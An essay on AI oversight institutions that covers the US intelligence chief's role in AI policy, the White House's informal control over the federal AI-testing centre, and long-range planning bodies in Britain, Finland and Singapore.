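### Should an intelligence chief lead AI policy?

Clayton justifies his involvement by saying that AI is both an opportunity and a threat, and that anything of that kind needs a firm grip, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. There are better arguments for his appointment. He already coordinates 18 agencies, so he is used to getting separate organisations to work together. He can compare what American companies report with what agencies learn about Chinese ones. He also briefs the president regularly, so warnings that reach him are less likely to get lost.

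The main objection is that Clayton now has to both judge the threat and help choose the policy, which breaks the convention that intelligence officers leave policy to others. Suppose Clayton recommends relying on companies' voluntary promises, and six months later an analyst in his office concludes that they aren't working. She would have to tell her boss that the policy he recommended had failed.

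William Casey, who ran the CIA from 1981 to 1987, also sat in President Reagan's cabinet and argued strongly for particular policies on Nicaragua and Iran. In 1987 George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told Congress that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence he received, because the people supplying it also helped make policy. His complaint doesn't prove that analysts had bent their judgements, but a reader who can't tell whether they have may ignore even an honest warning.

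Intelligence officials also keep more secrets than regulators do. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's membership partly addresses his concern, since the FTC's job includes protecting consumers. However, hospitals and banks can't fix a weakness if the government knows about it and keeps it secret from them.

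The appointment makes more sense for foreign threats than for American ones. Clayton's agencies are good at finding out what a Chinese laboratory is hiding, but the law restricts what they may collect on Americans, and American companies made the models involved in the best-known incidents of 2026. For American models, the government needs engineers who can test them and are allowed to say publicly when one fails.

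Trump could reduce the conflict while keeping Clayton as chairman. The National Intelligence Council could write its AI assessments without needing Clayton's approval and send them to Congress with any dissents attached. Clayton could also hand the chair to someone else after the 120 days.

### The testing centre and the White House

Those engineers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became its director, but within days the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then,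 on top of his main job.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. They also had it remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some people in the administration resented this, because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre continued to test models privately.

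In October the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

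Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that would embarrass AI companies, though there is no public evidence that it has. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, since a president who values the centre's advice may increase its funding but also want to control who hears that advice.

The informal arrangement is worse than an official transfer would be. If an order openly moved the centre, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. Now the Commerce Department and the White House can each say that the other made the decision. Members of Congress asked in August why publication had stopped, but staff who report to both the department and the White House may not know.

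The centre has good reason to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers, and even a ranking of models would help them choose one. But the centre could publish most of its findings a few months late, or say that a model had failed a test without describing how. If Congress set the publication schedule, the centre would find it harder to hide an unwelcome result, because people would notice a missing report.

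The centre still publishes some material. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more people can do with an AI system's help than without it. Such guidance could make companies' tests of their own models more reliable, but the public still wouldn't know how any particular model performed.

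The centre's budget is also a problem. It gets $10 million a year, which would pay about 50 people $200,000 each and leave nothing for computers or laboratory trials. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, points out that testers have to examine every step an agent takes, not just whether it booked the right flight, because it may have done something harmful along the way.

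The US road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results. It can buy the cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't stop a test by refusing to cooperate. To test an AI model before it goes on sale, by contrast, government testers depend on the company for access. Private firms that AI companies hire to test their models are in an even weaker position, because their clients can restrict what they see or stop hiring them.

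Small testing bodies can get results. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in one of its agents, and said it had fixed them within one business day. It also credited Britain's AI Security Institute with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had an interest in appearing cooperative, but these are specific repairs, and few forecasting groups can point to results as concrete.

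### Britain, Finland and Singapore

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models, as CAISI does in the United States, while the best-known bodies in Finland and Singapore try to get their governments to think further ahead.

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | Committee for the Future (Finland) | Centre for Strategic Futures (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Tests AI models and researches ways to make them safer | Replies to the government's long-term report and studies the effects of technology | Helps ministries think about distant risks and opportunities |
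| Access | Some unreleased models, if companies agree | Ministers and expert witnesses, but little secret material | Senior officials across the government |
| Independence | Part of the science department | Members come from government and opposition parties | Part of the Prime Minister's Office |
| Money and staff | About eight times CAISSI's budget | 17 members of parliament and a small staff | A small team of officials |
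| Protection | No law of its own | A permanent committee since 2000 | No law of its own, but the same party has governed since 1959 |

The AI Security Institute began as a task force under a Conservative government in 2023. It survived Labour's election victory the following year, which suggests that both main parties see some use in it. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a planned law would make it an arm's-length body. Parliament hasn't passed such a law, so a minister who disliked the institute's findings could close it without a vote.

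The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. This close link could put pressure on her colleagues, just as the White House could pressure CAISSI's staff. The important differences are that the British government announced the appointment and that the institute still publishes results.

The Cabinet Office coordinates Britain's wider work on risk and can see secret assessments. A single department normally leads on each danger, which works for a flood but is less suited to an AI system that disabled hospitals, banks and power stations, because that would involve several departments at once. After studying the response to covid, Heather Hallett recommended abolishing this arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge. The Cabinet Office would then have the authority to settle arguments,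 though departments would still employ most of the experts.

### Have the long-range bodies changed any decisions?

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term the government must send parliament a report on long-term issues, even if it would rather focus on short-term ones, and the committee prepares the reply. The committee also chooses subjects for itself, which Britain's advisers on respiratory viruses lacked the time to do before covid.

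The committee has limited power because it normally doesn't handle bills or decide what to spend. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio studied it and found little sign that it directly changed legislation. It may have more influence on its members. Jyrki Katainen chaired it before becoming prime minister, but it is hard to tell which of his decisions that experience changed.

Finland had an advantage when covid arrived because its National Emergency Supply Agency had kept stocks of medical equipment since the Cold War. The agency could send masks to hospitals in March 2020, though some were old. Its director resigned that April after the agency bought unsuitable masks from China. The agency raises much of its money from a small charge on energy, so it doesn't have to justify its funding to the finance minister every year.

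This is a better model than the Committee for the Future for anything officials need to store or maintain. A committee can warn ministers that masks may run out, but somebody still has to buy the masks and replace them when they expire. But because the charge brings in money automatically, it may keep paying for equipment nobody needs any more. An outside review every few years would help prevent this.

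Singapore's defence ministry started using scenarios, which are detailed stories about possible futures, in the 1980s, and the government later extended the method to its other ministries and agencies. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government built a computer system that searches for early signs of trouble. In 2009 it set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, which trains officials, writes about emerging issues and helps to prepare national scenarios.

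Singaporean officials have credited such work with changing policy. They have linked a national consultation on citizenship and shared values, which the government began in 1997, to a set of scenarios from that year. In one of them, "Hotel Singapore", people treated the country as a convenient place to stay but felt no loyalty to it. The link is plausible, but most of the people who make it were involved in the work, and ministers were already worried about citizens moving abroad.

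Covid was a harder test of Singapore's planning. In 2019 the country opened a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases, planned because of SARS. It proved useful when Covid arrived a few months later, but a country that had been through SARS might have built it without professional futurists. Officials also didn't prepare well enough for an outbreak in the crowded dormitories where about 300,000 migrant workers lived. By the end of 2020, dormitory residents accounted for more than 90% of the country's confirmed cases.

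Singapore's long-range planning therefore did not lead it to notice, or act on, a danger within its own borders. Perhaps nobody wrote a scenario that covered the danger, or the ministry responsible for the dormitories ignored one that did. A small team inside the Prime Minister's Office may also hesitate to criticise housing conditions on which a large part of the economy depends. A committee with opposition members might have been more willing to raise the subject, but would have had less power to fix the problem.

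Governments could learn more about the value of these bodies at very little cost. Before a ministry reads a long-range report, officials could record what it plans to build, buy or change over the next five years. A year later, they could record its plans again and compare the changes with those at a ministry that hadn't received the report. Even a small difference in how the two ministries' plans changed would be better evidence than the recollections of people who worked on the forecasts.
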